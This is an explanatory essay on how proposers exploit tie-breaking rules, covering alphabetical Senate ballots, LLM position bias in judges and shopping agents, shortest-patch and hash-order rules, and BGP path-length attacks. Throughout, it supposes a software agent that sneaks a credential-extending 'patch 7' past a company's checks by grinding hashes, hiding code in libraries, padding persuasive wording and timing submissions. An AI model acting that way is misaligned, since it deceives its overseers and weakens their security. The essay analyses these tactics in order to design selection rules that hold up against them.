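In 1922 the Australian parliament debated a new Senate ballot that would let candidates stand as a group. The responsible minister, Senator George Pearce, opposed an amendment to print party names because people might register misleading ones. Historic Hansard's *4 August 1922* (1922) records that he praised the bill's method of deciding ballot position because it was "arbitrary" and left no room for such tricks. The resulting law required surnames to be listed alphabetically.

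Labor's four Senate candidates in New South Wales at the October 1937 election were Amour, Armstrong, Arthur and Ashley, and all four won. In an editorial, *Election Strategy* (1937), the Otago Daily Times asked why chance had not produced Robinson, Smith, Taylor and Watson instead. The Biographical Dictionary of the Australian Senate, in its entry *AMOUR, Stanley Kerin (1900–1979)*, confirms that the party took advantage of the alphabetical list and that this helped the "four A's" into the Senate.

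The ballot made the trick more effective than it would have been in Ohio. Voting was compulsory, and voters had to number all the candidates in order of preference. The ballot paper identified groups by letter, without party names. A voter in a hurry could write 1, 2, 3 down the page, which gave the first group the highest preferences. According to *Double Dissolution*, an October 1937 news item in the Papers Past archive, the prime minister received party reports that thousands had done so. Those reports came from the losing side, which had a reason to blame the ballot.

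Nobody can say exactly how many votes the strategy gained. The Manawatu Standard's *Senate Election* (1937) gives national totals for the Senate and for the House of Representatives, which Australians elected at the same time:

| | House votes | House share | Senate votes | Senate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 1,555,146 | 43.2% | 1,699,172 | 48.5% |
| Government | 1,814,683 | 50.4% | 1,636,569 | 46.7% |
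| Others | 231,705 | 6.4% | 168,569 | 4.8% |

Labor did 5.3 points better in the Senate, where its group was at the top of the ballot paper in most states. This is consistent with a large effect of position but doesn't measure it, because the two elections had different candidates and the totals combine states where Labor was listed first with at least one where it was not. The Otago editorial named South Australia and Queensland as the exceptions, while the later report named only Queensland.

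The voting system magnified the effect, whatever its size, because it tended to give the leading group all of a state's vacant seats. Labor won 16 of the 19 seats with less than half of the first-preference vote. *Australian Elections*, another report in Papers Past, recorded that Pearce, who had defended the rule in 1922, lost his seat in Western Australia.

Alphabetical order was open to manipulation, even though Pearce was right that it had nothing to do with merit. The rule was known in advance, so the party could select candidates whose surnames already suited it. A software agent can exploit such a rule more easily because it can change a patch's sort key directly, just as firms can choose names that put them at the top of a directory.

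### A draw or a rotation

Australia's remedy was to decide the order by lot. Under the *Commonwealth Electoral Act 1940*, as soon as nominations closed, the electoral officer wrote each group's names on a slip, sealed the slips in identical envelopes and put them in a locked ballot-box. The officer then shook and rotated the box, and anyone else present could do the same. A different official took out the envelopes one at a time, and the groups appeared on the ballot in that order. A party gained nothing by nominating people called Armstrong, because it had to name its candidates before anyone knew the order.

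The modern procedure adds a second draw. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Positions on the ballot paper* describes how a blindfolded person first draws numbered balls to give each candidate a number. The balls then go back into the container, and a second draw sets the order on the ballot. The public can watch both draws, which makes it harder for an official to favour a candidate, a risk with any random method.

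Under the 1940 Act, candidates in a group could still choose the order of their own names if they all sent the electoral officer the same order by noon on nomination day. Otherwise, a draw decided that order too. The company could copy this arrangement by letting the agent rank its own patches and drawing lots between the agent's list and the developer's. The agent could put patch 7 first on its list, but the agent's chance of winning would be one half however many patches it submitted, whereas in a draw between individual patches, submitting more would raise its chance.

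Many researchers prefer rotation to a draw. *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire* (MacInnis, Miller and colleagues, 2021) recommends rotating names across voters. Koppell and Steen compare a lottery for first place to a state programme that gives one randomly chosen candidate a cash grant. Each candidate has the same chance beforehand, but the winner still enters the election with an unearned advantage. A federal court nevertheless upheld New York's lottery in the Koppell lawsuit.

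To see the difference, suppose that 490 of 1,000 voters prefer Adams, 480 prefer Baker, and the other 30 vote for the first name on their ballot.

| Order on the ballots | Adams | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Adams first on all | 520 | 480 |
| Baker first on all | 490 | 510 |
| Each first on half | 505 | 495 |

A draw produces one of the first two rows, so Baker wins half the time despite having fewer supporters. Rotation produces the third row, in which the 30 indifferent voters split evenly and the others decide the result. But with rotation, officials have to print several versions of the ballot and count them correctly, and a sample ballot no longer matches every voter's. Koppell and Steen point out that electronic voting machines could rotate the names for each voter at little cost.

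Rotation works because an election adds up many choices. The company makes only one choice for its login page, so it can't list patch 7 first on some ballots and second on others and then add up the results. Whichever entry is listed first wins. The draw is the only part of the remedy that carries over to a single choice, where it decides the outcome instead of giving one side a small advantage.

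The company might rotate the order, listing the agent first for one fault and the developer first for the next. Each would then win half of the choices in which both had a permitted patch. But the agent would know when its turn was coming, so it could submit harmless patches whenever the developer was first and save the longer credentials for its own turn, when they would be certain to win. Candidates can't exploit rotation this way because they run in all the precincts at once and can't be a different candidate in each.

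A separate draw for each fault, held after both sides have submitted, removes that certainty. The agent has a one-half chance of winning each draw, but it can try again if losing carries no penalty. If its patches for three successive faults all include the same change to the credentials, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent.

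## Language-model agents that favour the first option

A company that dislikes a rule that picks the first-listed patch could have a second language model choose the best of the permitted patches. That model must still pick one even when it rates several as equally good, so its tendencies act as an unwritten tie-breaking rule. The company may never learn what that rule is, but the agent that wrote the patches can find out by running the same model on practice lists, if anyone can rent it.

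Most of the evidence on these habits comes from simulated markets, where an AI agent chooses between products and the proposers are the sellers and software authors who want theirs picked.

### Two identical tools

A language model can call tools, which are outside programs such as a weather service, and it chooses among them by reading descriptions written by their developers. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a request and two copies of a tool that could answer it, with identical descriptions. GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80.2 percent of cases and the second in 13.6 percent. It could call both, and it used at least one correctly in 81.0 percent of cases, so it succeeded with the second copy alone in less than 1 percent. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, used the first copy correctly in 76.7 percent of cases and the second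 in none.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, ran a similar test on two newer small models from OpenAI, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, and required them to call exactly one tool. When the listings were identical, they chose the first tool roughly 86 percent of the time and the second 14 percent, a gap of about 72 points. In an exploratory test, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings in only 21 percent of trials, so a tool author would have done better to be listed second.

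The effect is weaker when the model has other grounds for choosing between the tools. GPT-5.4-nano's gap fell from 72 points to 47 when the listings were equivalent but not identical, and to zero when one tool didn't cover the region or language that the request needed.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the price premium needed to cancel the advantage of being listed first. They offered shopping models two identical products and raised the price of one step by step. At equal prices, every model chose the first product almost every time. A premium of 3.2 percent or less cancelled this advantage with the most price-sensitive models. The premium needed was 14 percent for GPT-4o mini and more than 80 percent for two models that barely reacted to price.

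When the chooser pays attention to price, a seller listed first therefore wins nearly every exact tie but gains very little when the options aren't tied. Averages hide this difference, as they do with voters. Across all the trials in which Buecheler and colleagues attached sales claims to products and varied their prices, GPT-4o chose the first product only 56.3 percent of the time. Where the claims had little influence, it did so about 65 percent of the time.

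### Places on a page

With more than two options, the favoured place may not be the first. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions, varied prices, ratings and labels at random, and fitted each model's choices with a standard formula:

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / (exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈))

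P(j) is the probability that the model buys product j, and Uⱼ is a score that adds up the effects of the product's position, price, rating and other features. If the eight products differ only in position, the other effects cancel out, so the fitted position effects show how each model breaks an eight-way tie. Without position bias, each position would get 12.5 percent of purchases.

| Model | Best place | Share | Worst place | Share |
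|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

All three models favour the top row, but a seller in the top left corner would get three times an even share from GPT-4.1 and slightly less than an even share from Claude Sonnet 4.

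An owner can't easily remove such habits by instructing the model. When Allouah and colleagues told the models to ignore position, the effects remained. When they replaced the page with a plain text list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. The habits can also change without warning. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. A proposer who relies on these habits has to test them again after each update.

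Some models choose by position even when the options clearly differ. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels with different prices and ratings, and showed each set of hotels in both orders. Five small open models chose the hotel listed first in 88 to 100 percent of tasks, so whoever ordered the list effectively determined their choices. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves, although some still favoured one position. Models in the Qwen3 family, apart from the smallest, picked the earlier hotel only about 20 percent of the time.

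### The first offer to arrive

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, simulated a live market, where offers arrive one at a time and a buyer can accept one before seeing the rest. Customers' agents searched for a restaurant or a building contractor, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid for one.

Bansal and colleagues separately tested the order of search results and the order in which proposals arrived. When three identical businesses appeared in the search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. But every model strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, which won 60 to 100 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues report that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, where the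 first proposal won 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent.

Bansal and colleagues infer that the agents took the first acceptable offer without really comparing it with others, much as some voters may settle for the first acceptable name on a ballot. Shuffling can't correct this, because the agent may pay before there is a list to shuffle.

Breaking ties in favour of the first acceptable offer also makes sellers compete on speed. Suppose two restaurants can each supply the same meal at a profit of $10. If they reply equally fast, each wins half the orders and expects $5 per order. A restaurant that spends $1 per order on replying slightly sooner wins every order and keeps $9. Its rival then has a reason to spend $2, and this can continue until they are spending most of the profit on speed, while the customer gets the same meal at the same price. A restaurant that takes longer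 to prepare a better offer loses the sale before it replies. Bitcoin's first-received rule for competing blocks also rewards speed.

A buyer can collect offers until a fixed deadline and only then compare them, so that neither restaurant gains anything by replying sooner if both meet the deadline. The company with the broken login page could do the same, but its users would stay locked out all afternoon if its developer needed that long.

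Agents sometimes adopt arrival order as a rule among themselves. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents separate programming tasks and one shared machine to run code on. In each round, the agents bid credits for time on the machine, could bargain in private, and then voted on the order. The agents' instructions made bids the main criterion but left other rules open, including how to break ties between bids.

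Agents appealed to their place in the queue in 27 percent of rounds with Claude Haiku 4.5, 22 percent with Kimi K3, 6 percent with Claude Opus 5 and none with GPT-5.6 Luna. These figures are approximate because language models classified the transcripts. One agent objected that queue order was "not a merit signal" and had never been used to break ties. Another proposed putting the lowest task number first as a neutral rule, and a different agent later cited that rule as established. The rule is easy to apply, but the agent with the lowest number wins every tie while it keeps that number.

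### Judges and the swap test

The company's second model would work much like a language-model judge, which reads two answers and picks the better one. Developers use such judges to compare AI systems because human graders cost far more. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that most judges favoured the answer shown first. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) noted that GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second.

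The usual test is to ask the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time. Suppose the judge gives +2 if the first answer is much better, −2 if the second is much better, and whole numbers in between for closer cases. Let *q* be its preference for one particular answer, the candidate, and let *b* be its preference for whatever comes first. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates the two as follows:

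verdict with the candidate first = q + b

verdict with the candidate second = −q + b

The quantity *q* is half the difference between the two verdicts, and *b* is half their sum. If the judge gives +2 with the candidate first and 0 with it second, both *q* and *b* are 1. If it gives +1 both times, *q* is 0 and *b* is 1, so the judge has no preference between the answers and favours whichever comes first.

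By the same formulas, order matters most when answers are close in quality. One position wins both times only if *q* is smaller than *b* in absolute value. If one answer is much better, *q* is large and that answer wins from either position. With real judges, *b* can vary from one pair to the next, but *DIAL* (2026) also notes that order sensitivity depends on how difficult the comparison is.

Asking a judge the same question again in the same order doesn't expose a bias toward the first answer, because a biased judge can give the same verdict each time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers shown in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate departed from 50 percent. The departure ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. The two most biased judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5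 Flash, also scored above 0.95 on a measure of how consistently a judge repeats its verdicts.

### Whether newer models are less biased

More capable models mostly show less position bias when they act as judges. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias was generally worse in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and that larger size and longer reasoning reduced it. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 departed from an even split by only 0.4 points. But newer models aren't always less biased. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, departed by 8.3 points, while GPT-4o, almost two years older, departed by 4.5.

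A model's position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a moderate departure of 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test. *BayesJudge* (2026) had the same model compare summaries and found 908 pairs on which its verdict changed with the order. The model chose the second summary both times for 794 of those pairs and the first both times for one. A low bias score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how a judge will treat patches.

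Models show no comparable improvement on exact ties. The 72-point gap Wang found for the two GPT-5.4 models is about as large as the 67-point gap Faghih and colleagues found for GPT-4.1 a year earlier, although GPT-4.1 could call both tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned almost as far in the opposite direction. A more capable judge can notice smaller differences between two answers, but identical options have none. Wang tested no models released after early 2026, so these results don't show how the newest models handle exact ties.

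### What shuffling achieves

If the company shuffles the ten patches before its second model reads them, a model that always takes the first entry picks patch 7 one time in ten. The result is the same for any habit that depends only on position. Suppose the model takes the entry in place 1 with probability p₁, the entry in place 2 with probability p₂, and so on. Patch 7 is equally likely to land in each place, so its chance of winning is:

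(p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) / 10 = 1/10

The probabilities must add up to 1 because the model always picks something. The company therefore doesn't need to know which position its model favours, or whether an update has changed that. But like any fair draw, shuffling gives no protection if the agent has filled the list with versions of patch 7.

The company can check whether position decided the agent's choice between two patches by asking twice, with the order swapped the second time. If the agent picks the same patch both times, the company can discount position. If it picks a different patch but in the same position, the company has found a tie and still needs a rule to settle it.

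Averaging over both orders is useful for measuring models but does little to correct a single choice. Buecheler and colleagues point out that when the order is balanced, a chooser that always takes the first option picks each product half the time, just as an indifferent one would. Position bias also cancels out of Kireyev's pooled estimates, but the five position-bound models still book whichever hotel comes first on each customer's list.

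### Persuasive wording

None of these methods removes the influence of wording, because an option's description moves with it when the order changes. In the formulas for judges, praise raises *q* but doesn't change *b*, so swapping the order doesn't cancel its effect. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's preferences about presentation without an added assumption or outside evidence about which answers are better.

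Faghih and colleagues added a sentence to the description of one of two identical tools, claiming that it was the most effective and that models should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B then used that tool more than seven times as often as the other, and combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven. The researchers ran these tests in both orders, so position can't explain the results. In an exploratory test by Wang with five tools, where a fair draw would pick each tool 20 percent of the time, three of four models chose the one with the most promotional wording in every trial, wherever it stood in the list.

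Some models that show little position bias still respond to claims of popularity. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), changing an option's position changed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only one or two points in two of the tests. In the shopping test, claims such as high sales figures cut accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 points across all the models.

Praise can also do more than break ties. Wang gave GPT-5.4-nano some tasks that only one of two tools could handle, because the other's stated limit was too small. The model picked the inadequate tool in 16 percent of trials when neither listing contained praise, and in 51 percent when the inadequate tool's listing did. If a separate permission check removes every forbidden patch first, praise can only affect the choice among permitted ones. But praise might get a forbidden patch accepted if the same model both checks permission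 and chooses the patch.

Warning the model is an unreliable defence. Wang told five models that some tools came from commercial partners, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 became noticeably less likely to choose the promoted tool. Changing the tool descriptions worked better. When Wang replaced the prose with labelled fields for each tool's capabilities and limits, and removed the sales text, GPT-5.4-nano chose correctly on 88 percent of the tasks with numeric limits, up from 49 percent.

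The company could similarly hide the agent's description of each patch, strip the comments from the code, and show its second model only the remaining code and the test results. But to compare the patches, the model would still have to read code that the agent wrote.

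## Shortest and alphabetically first rules

The company can avoid relying on a model's judgement by taking the shortest patch. Anyone who counts the characters gets the same answer, regardless of the order of the list or how much the agent praises its work. This rule also seems to favour the company, because its staff can check a short patch quickly and a short patch has less room for anything unwanted.

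This is partly right. Patch 7 has to repair the clock arithmetic and also extend the credentials, which usually takes extra text, so a patch from the company's developer that makes only the repair will usually be shorter. But some harmful changes remove text. If a faulty expiry check is logging users out, deleting the check will also keep them logged in. The deletion adds no text, and it passes unless one of the forty tests checks for sessions that should have ended.

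### Searching harder and moving text elsewhere

The developer could also lose her head start because length depends on effort. Most programmers stop when their code works, so a first draft is rarely as short as it could be. Suppose the shortest version of patch 7 is 10 characters longer than the shortest plain repair, and the length of each draft is equally likely to fall anywhere from the shortest possible to 100 characters more. If the agent and the developer each write one draft, the agent's is shorter about 40 percent of the time. If the agent privately writes 100 drafts and submits the shortest, it wins about 89 percent of the time. It can't win if the developer finds the shortest plain repair, but she would need to write many drafts to do that.

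The agent may also have more short texts to choose from, because any large number would suit it, while the company wants one particular value. If the program measures credential lifetimes in seconds, the honest setting of one hour is 3600, which takes four characters. Thirty days is 2592000, which takes seven, but the agent could write 3e6 instead, which takes only three. Many programming languages read 3e6 as three million, and three million seconds is almost 35 days.

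The agent can also win by moving text to a place the company doesn't measure. Programs can call libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. If the agent first publishes a library named q, with a function f that does everything patch 7 does, the patch shrinks to 14 characters of Python code, "import q;q.f()". A developer who writes out her repair in full is unlikely to produce a shorter patch.

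The company could count the library's text too, but every patch relies on some code outside it, including the language's built-in functions and the operating system. A workable rule would list in advance which outside code doesn't count toward a patch's length, and count everything else. The agent must not be able to add code to that list, because an agent that also maintains the company's shared library could insert a useful function months before the patch, as part of an unrelated change.

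### Length depends on the language

A library function is like a new word in the language, because one name replaces many lines. Changing the language can therefore reverse the order of two patches even if nobody hides any code. Suppose two patches make the same clock repair, and both rewrite the line that sets how long automated credentials last. One keeps the lifetime at an hour, and patch 7 makes it thirty days. The rest of the text is identical, so the lifetime setting determines which patch is shorter.

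| Notation | One hour | Thirty days | Shorter patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds, as in web cookies | 3600 (4 characters) | 2592000 (7) | The honest one |
| Days, as in spreadsheets | 1/24 (4) | 30 (2) | Patch 7 |
| Python's time library | timedelta(hours=1) (18) | timedelta(days=30) (18) | Neither |

A mathematical result called the invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program in language A that produces the text x. Theorists call this the Kolmogorov complexity of x, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every text x:

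|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in A that reads and runs programs written in B. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x, so K_A(x) exceeds K_B(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. Likewise, K_B(x) exceeds K_A(x) by at most the length of an interpreter for A written in B. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter.

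The constant doesn't depend on x, so it becomes negligible as texts grow longer, and theorists can often ignore the choice of language. Patches are too short for the constant to be negligible. Suppose x needs a longer program than y in language A. Switching to B can shorten the program for x by up to c and lengthen the one for y by up to c, so the order is guaranteed to stay the same only if the original gap is more than 2c. If the interpreter takes 10,000 characters, the gap must exceed 20,000, but the two patches in the table differ by at most three. The theorem also applies only to the shortest possible programs, while the company compares whatever texts it receives.

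Whoever chooses the measuring language can therefore choose the winner, for example by designing a language in which a single symbol stands for the whole of patch 7. The company itself should choose the language before it sees any patches.

### A proven minimum and the shortest patch found

If the company accepted only a patch that was provably the shortest possible, and broke any remaining ties alphabetically, the agent would have no choice of patch. Without proof that no shorter patch exists, the company gets only the shortest patch the agent reveals, and the agent may have withheld a shorter, harmless one. Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, proposed a way to make an untrusted solver reveal the shortest, alphabetically earliest proof of a theorem, but he later added a note that the scheme doesn't work.

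Proving that a patch is the shortest one that does its job requires ruling out every shorter text, and no general method can do this for programs. Somebody can disprove the claim by producing a single shorter patch that does the same job.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a 50,000-character program, called the certifier, eventually approves every program that is the shortest with its behaviour, and never approves any other. A programmer could then write a search program that contains the certifier and tries it on all possible programs, giving each a little more time in turn, until it approves one longer than 100,000 characters. The search will eventually find one, because there are infinitely many behaviours and only a finite number of programs with 100,000 characters or fewer. The search program then runs the approved program, so it produces the same results. But the search program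 is just the certifier plus a few lines, perhaps 51,000 characters in all, so the approved program was not the shortest, which contradicts the assumption about the certifier.

A minimum can still be proved when the problem is small. Suppose the company wants the shortest way to write 3600 using the ten digits, a decimal point, the letter e and the four signs of arithmetic. These 16 symbols form 16 + 16² + 16³ = 4,368 texts of up to three characters. A computer can evaluate all of them, and none equals 3600. Exactly two four-character texts do, "3600" and "36e2". Computers normally sort digits before letters, so "3600" comes first. Everybody who applies the rule correctly gets this answer, however good they are at searching.

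Checking every shorter text soon becomes impractical. With the 95 characters on a standard keyboard, there are about 10⁷⁹ texts of 40 characters. Some larger problems have enough structure that a program doesn't need to list every option. Given a complete road map, for example, it can find the shortest route and prove that no other is shorter.

For most patches, the best the company can do is hold an open contest, in which anyone may submit a shorter patch before a deadline and the agent wins only if nobody does. This gives real protection when the other entrants are independent and good at shortening code, but very little when the agent is much better at it than they are.

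### Path length in internet routing

Internet routing shows what can happen when the proposer reports its own sort key. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, each with its own number, that exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network announces to its neighbours that it can reach a block of addresses and lists the networks along the way. Each network is supposed to add its own number before passing the announcement on. If a network hears of several routes to the same addresses and nothing more important separates them, it prefers the path with the fewest networks on it.

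The announcing network is like the proposer, and the receiving network is like the chooser. Neither has a complete map, so the receiving network can't work out the shortest path for itself.

Path length is one step in a chain of tie-breakers. *How Secure are Secure Interdomain Routing Protocols?* (Goldberg, Schapira and colleagues, 2010) models the chain in three steps. A network first prefers routes through its customers, who pay it, then through peers, who exchange traffic with it for free, and last through providers, whom it must pay. Among equally preferred routes it takes the shortest, and if several are equally short, it takes the one whose next network has the lowest number. Real routers use more steps. In Nokia's manual *BGP decision process*, local preference is step 7 and path length is step 9. The BGP standard, *BGP-4* (Rekhter, 2006), ends with arbitrary criteria, first the lowest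 router identifier and then the lowest neighbour address.

Goldberg and colleagues simulated attacks on a 2009 map of the internet. In one example, a Canadian internet provider tries to attract traffic meant for an Austrian network by announcing the shortest path that the security system in use will accept.

| Security system | What the attacker announces | Networks whose traffic it attracts |
|---|---|---|
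| None | That it owns the Austrian addresses | 75% |
| Check on who owns the addresses | A direct link to the owner, which doesn't exist | 25% |
| soBGP, which also checks that links exist | A path over real links that isn't open to it | 10% |
| S-BGP, which checks signatures along the path | A shorter path that a neighbour really offered, though it uses another | 1.7% |
| None, with honest behaviour | The path it really uses | 0.9% |

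Stronger checks force the attacker to announce longer paths, which attract less traffic. But across randomly chosen pairs of attacker and victim, S-BGP did little better than soBGP. Even with S-BGP, the attacker had more than a 10 percent chance of attracting traffic from at least a tenth of all networks, compared with about 0.01 percent for a network that behaved normally. The researchers explain that paths average only about five steps, so the checks can't force the attacker to announce a much longer one.

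Attackers also gained more by announcing a path to extra neighbours than by shortening it. A network wouldn't normally pass a route from one provider to another, because it would be paying both to carry other people's traffic. If it does, the second provider sees a route through a paying customer and prefers it, even to a shorter route through a peer. The provider applies this preference before comparing path lengths, so the attacker doesn't need a shorter path. A company with a shortest rule should therefore also check what it compares before length. For example, if it ranks patches by test results first, an agent that can influence the tests doesn't need to write a shorter patch.

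A simple filter worked well as a defence in the simulations. About 85 percent of networks have no customers, so they have no reason to announce anybody else's addresses. If their providers reject such announcements, only the other 15 percent can carry out these attacks. A provider can do this without trusting the announced path because it knows which addresses its direct customers own.

### How well networks check paths today

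Most networks still can't verify the paths they receive. *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) describes BGPsec, a standard for signing each step of a path, as "essentially undeployed". Any network that doesn't use BGPsec removes the signatures from paths that cross it, so early adopters gain little.

A network can forge a shorter path by leaving out a number. Herdes, Walters and Zhang, in *Enforcing the First AS in BGP AS_PATHs*, describe a network that pays two providers according to how much traffic each delivers. One provider removes its own number from the path it announces, so its route looks one step shorter. Distant networks that had been using the other provider's route then switch to the shortened one, and the provider that announced it earns more.

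A receiving network can stop this by checking that the first number on a path belongs to the neighbour that sent it. Herdes and colleagues at Cloudflare sent announcements that would fail this check to 14 of the largest carriers, and seven accepted them. The check has been available for years, but several router makers leave it off by default, partly because some internet exchanges legitimately pass on routes without adding their own numbers.

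A newer system, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), lets each network publish a signed list of its providers. If an attacker announces a false direct link to a victim that has published a list, a receiving network can reject the path because the attacker isn't on the list. The attacker can get around this by inserting one of the victim's real providers between itself and the victim. APNIC (2026), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, points out that this makes the forged path longer and less attractive. If that provider has also published a list, the attacker must insert another network.

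ASPA doesn't prove that an announcement travelled along the path it lists. In simulations, Furuness, Morris and colleagues found in *Securing BGP ASAP* that as adoption approached 20 percent, attackers did better by announcing the shortest path consistent with the published lists than by inventing a direct link to the victim. The check removed some forged paths, and the attackers then chose the remaining one that did best on the next criterion. Networks also sometimes repeat their own number to make a path look longer and discourage traffic. Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects*, the draft standard for these checks, that ASPA can't detect an attacker who removes the repeats.

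About 0.5 percent of networks had published provider lists when APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) appeared in February. By late July the share had grown to 2.54 percent, according to figures from the carrier Hurricane Electric in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*. A list protects a network only if others check it, and APNIC reported in July that few did. The checking procedure was still a draft in August.

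The order of the steps matters here too. Servillo and colleagues cite research, based on a survey of 100 network operators, that found partial path checking protects well if operators prefer secure routes but much less if they prefer short ones. Furuness and colleagues note that most operators would rather compare length first, so a short unsigned path beats a longer signed one. The arrangement with the forty tests is safer in this respect because the company rejects forbidden patches before it compares lengths.

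Unlike a network, which has to trust the path length it receives, the company can count a patch's characters itself, so the agent can't lie about them. But an agent that moves code into a library still gains in much the same way as a provider that leaves its number off a path, because the chooser counts only what the proposer left visible.

### Names chosen for the alphabet

An alphabetical rule is easier to game than a shortest rule. Like the Australian parties, many firms exploited alphabetical order when customers looked for tradespeople in printed telephone directories. McDevitt (2011) studied Illinois plumbers in *"A" Business by Any Other Name* and found that about 21 percent of firms in the city of Chicago used names that began with an A or a number, such as A-AAAA Sewer & Drains.

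These firms received, on average, more than five times as many complaints at the Better Business Bureau as other plumbers. They were also more likely to advertise heavily and to serve the Chicago area, both of which were associated with more complaints. After adjusting for those differences and for the firms' size and age, McDevitt found that they received 3.4 times as many complaints. Some firms used several names at once, which was also associated with more complaints, and adjusting for that reduced the ratio to 2.0. In the Chicago area, firms with alphabetically early names charged about 8.4 percent more for a typical two-hour job, other things being equal. The version McDevitt published in 2014 reports the same fivefold difference in complaints.

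McDevitt doubts that firms at the top of the directory get more complaints just because they have more customers, since they had no more employees than other firms and not significantly more online reviews. Their average ratings were also lower on three review services. But complaints are a rough measure of quality. The median firm had none, and a few firms accounted for most of them, so many plumbers with early names may do good work.

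McDevitt explains the pattern by the kinds of customer each name attracts. Someone with one broken pipe calls the first number in the directory, while a landlord with many pipes looks further for a good plumber. In the model, a plumber charges a fixed fee for the visit and more if the work succeeds. For example, a poor plumber might complete 20 percent of jobs and a good one 90 percent. Firms with early names might charge $120 for a visit and another $120 for completing a small job, while firms with later names might charge $100 for a visit and another $200 for completing a large job.

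| | Expected income with an early name | Expected income with a later name |
|---|---|---|
| Poor plumber | 120 + 0.2 × 120 = $144 | 100 + 0.2 × 200 = $140 |
| Good plumber | 120 + 0.9 × 120 = $228 | 100 + 0.9 × 200 = $280 |

The poor plumber does better with a name that comes early in the alphabet, and the good plumber does better with a later one. Being listed first is worth most to firms that would do badly if customers compared them carefully.

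The good plumber avoids an early name only because some customers search beyond the top of the list. A chooser bound by an alphabetical rule never does, so the agent loses nothing by using an early name. If the company sorts patches by file name, the agent can call its file "aaa". If the company sorts by the text itself, the agent can begin patch 7 with a Python comment, which starts with #, a symbol that computers normally sort before any letter or digit. The developer can do the same, but then whoever finds the name or text that sorts earliest wins, unless the company first rewrites every patch in one standard form.

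Alphabetical order is much harder to exploit when it only decides between texts that are already as short as possible, such as "3600" and "36e2". If the agent adds a comment, its text becomes longer and loses.

### When only one answer is possible

Suppose the company removes all these freedoms by fixing the notation and having its own program fill in the lifetime of automated credentials. The program tries every possible text, shortest first and in alphabetical order within each length, and stops at the first that passes the forty tests. The agent has no part in the choice, and anyone who repeats the procedure will get the same answer.

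None of the tests covers the lifetime of these credentials, so any valid number passes, and the program stops at 0. Many programs treat a time limit of 0 as no limit. If the company's login system is one of them, the credentials will never expire. With Patch 7, they would have expired after thirty days.

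## Hash ordering and the search for a winning variant

Shortest-first and alphabetical order both favour particular texts, which is why a lifetime of 0 won. A hash has no useful connection with a text's length, spelling or effect. If the company hashes every permitted patch with SHA-256 and picks the one with the lowest hash, a patch that nobody has tailored to the rule is as likely to win as any other.

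Designers of distributed systems have a further reason to order by hash. When thousands of computers must settle the same tie without a central authority, each can compute the hashes itself and get the same answer. They don't need to trust anyone to toss a coin, agree on which entry arrived first, or give any member a permanent rank. The company would benefit too, because an auditor with copies of the ten patches could confirm that the right one won and that no employee had picked a favourite.

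Hash ordering is vulnerable to grinding because the agent writes the text and can hash as many versions as it likes before submitting one. A laptop that hashes "Hello, world!0", "Hello, world!1" and so on takes a few milliseconds to reach a hash that begins with 0000, at "Hello, world!4250".

The agent can do the same by adding a numbered comment to patch 7. The comment doesn't change what the patch does, so every variant still passes the forty tests and extends the credentials. The agent can also avoid a suspicious number by varying details that look ordinary, such as a variable's name or the order of two unrelated lines. If the patch has twenty such places with two options each, the agent has 2²⁰ variants to choose from, or just over a million.

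### How many variants it takes

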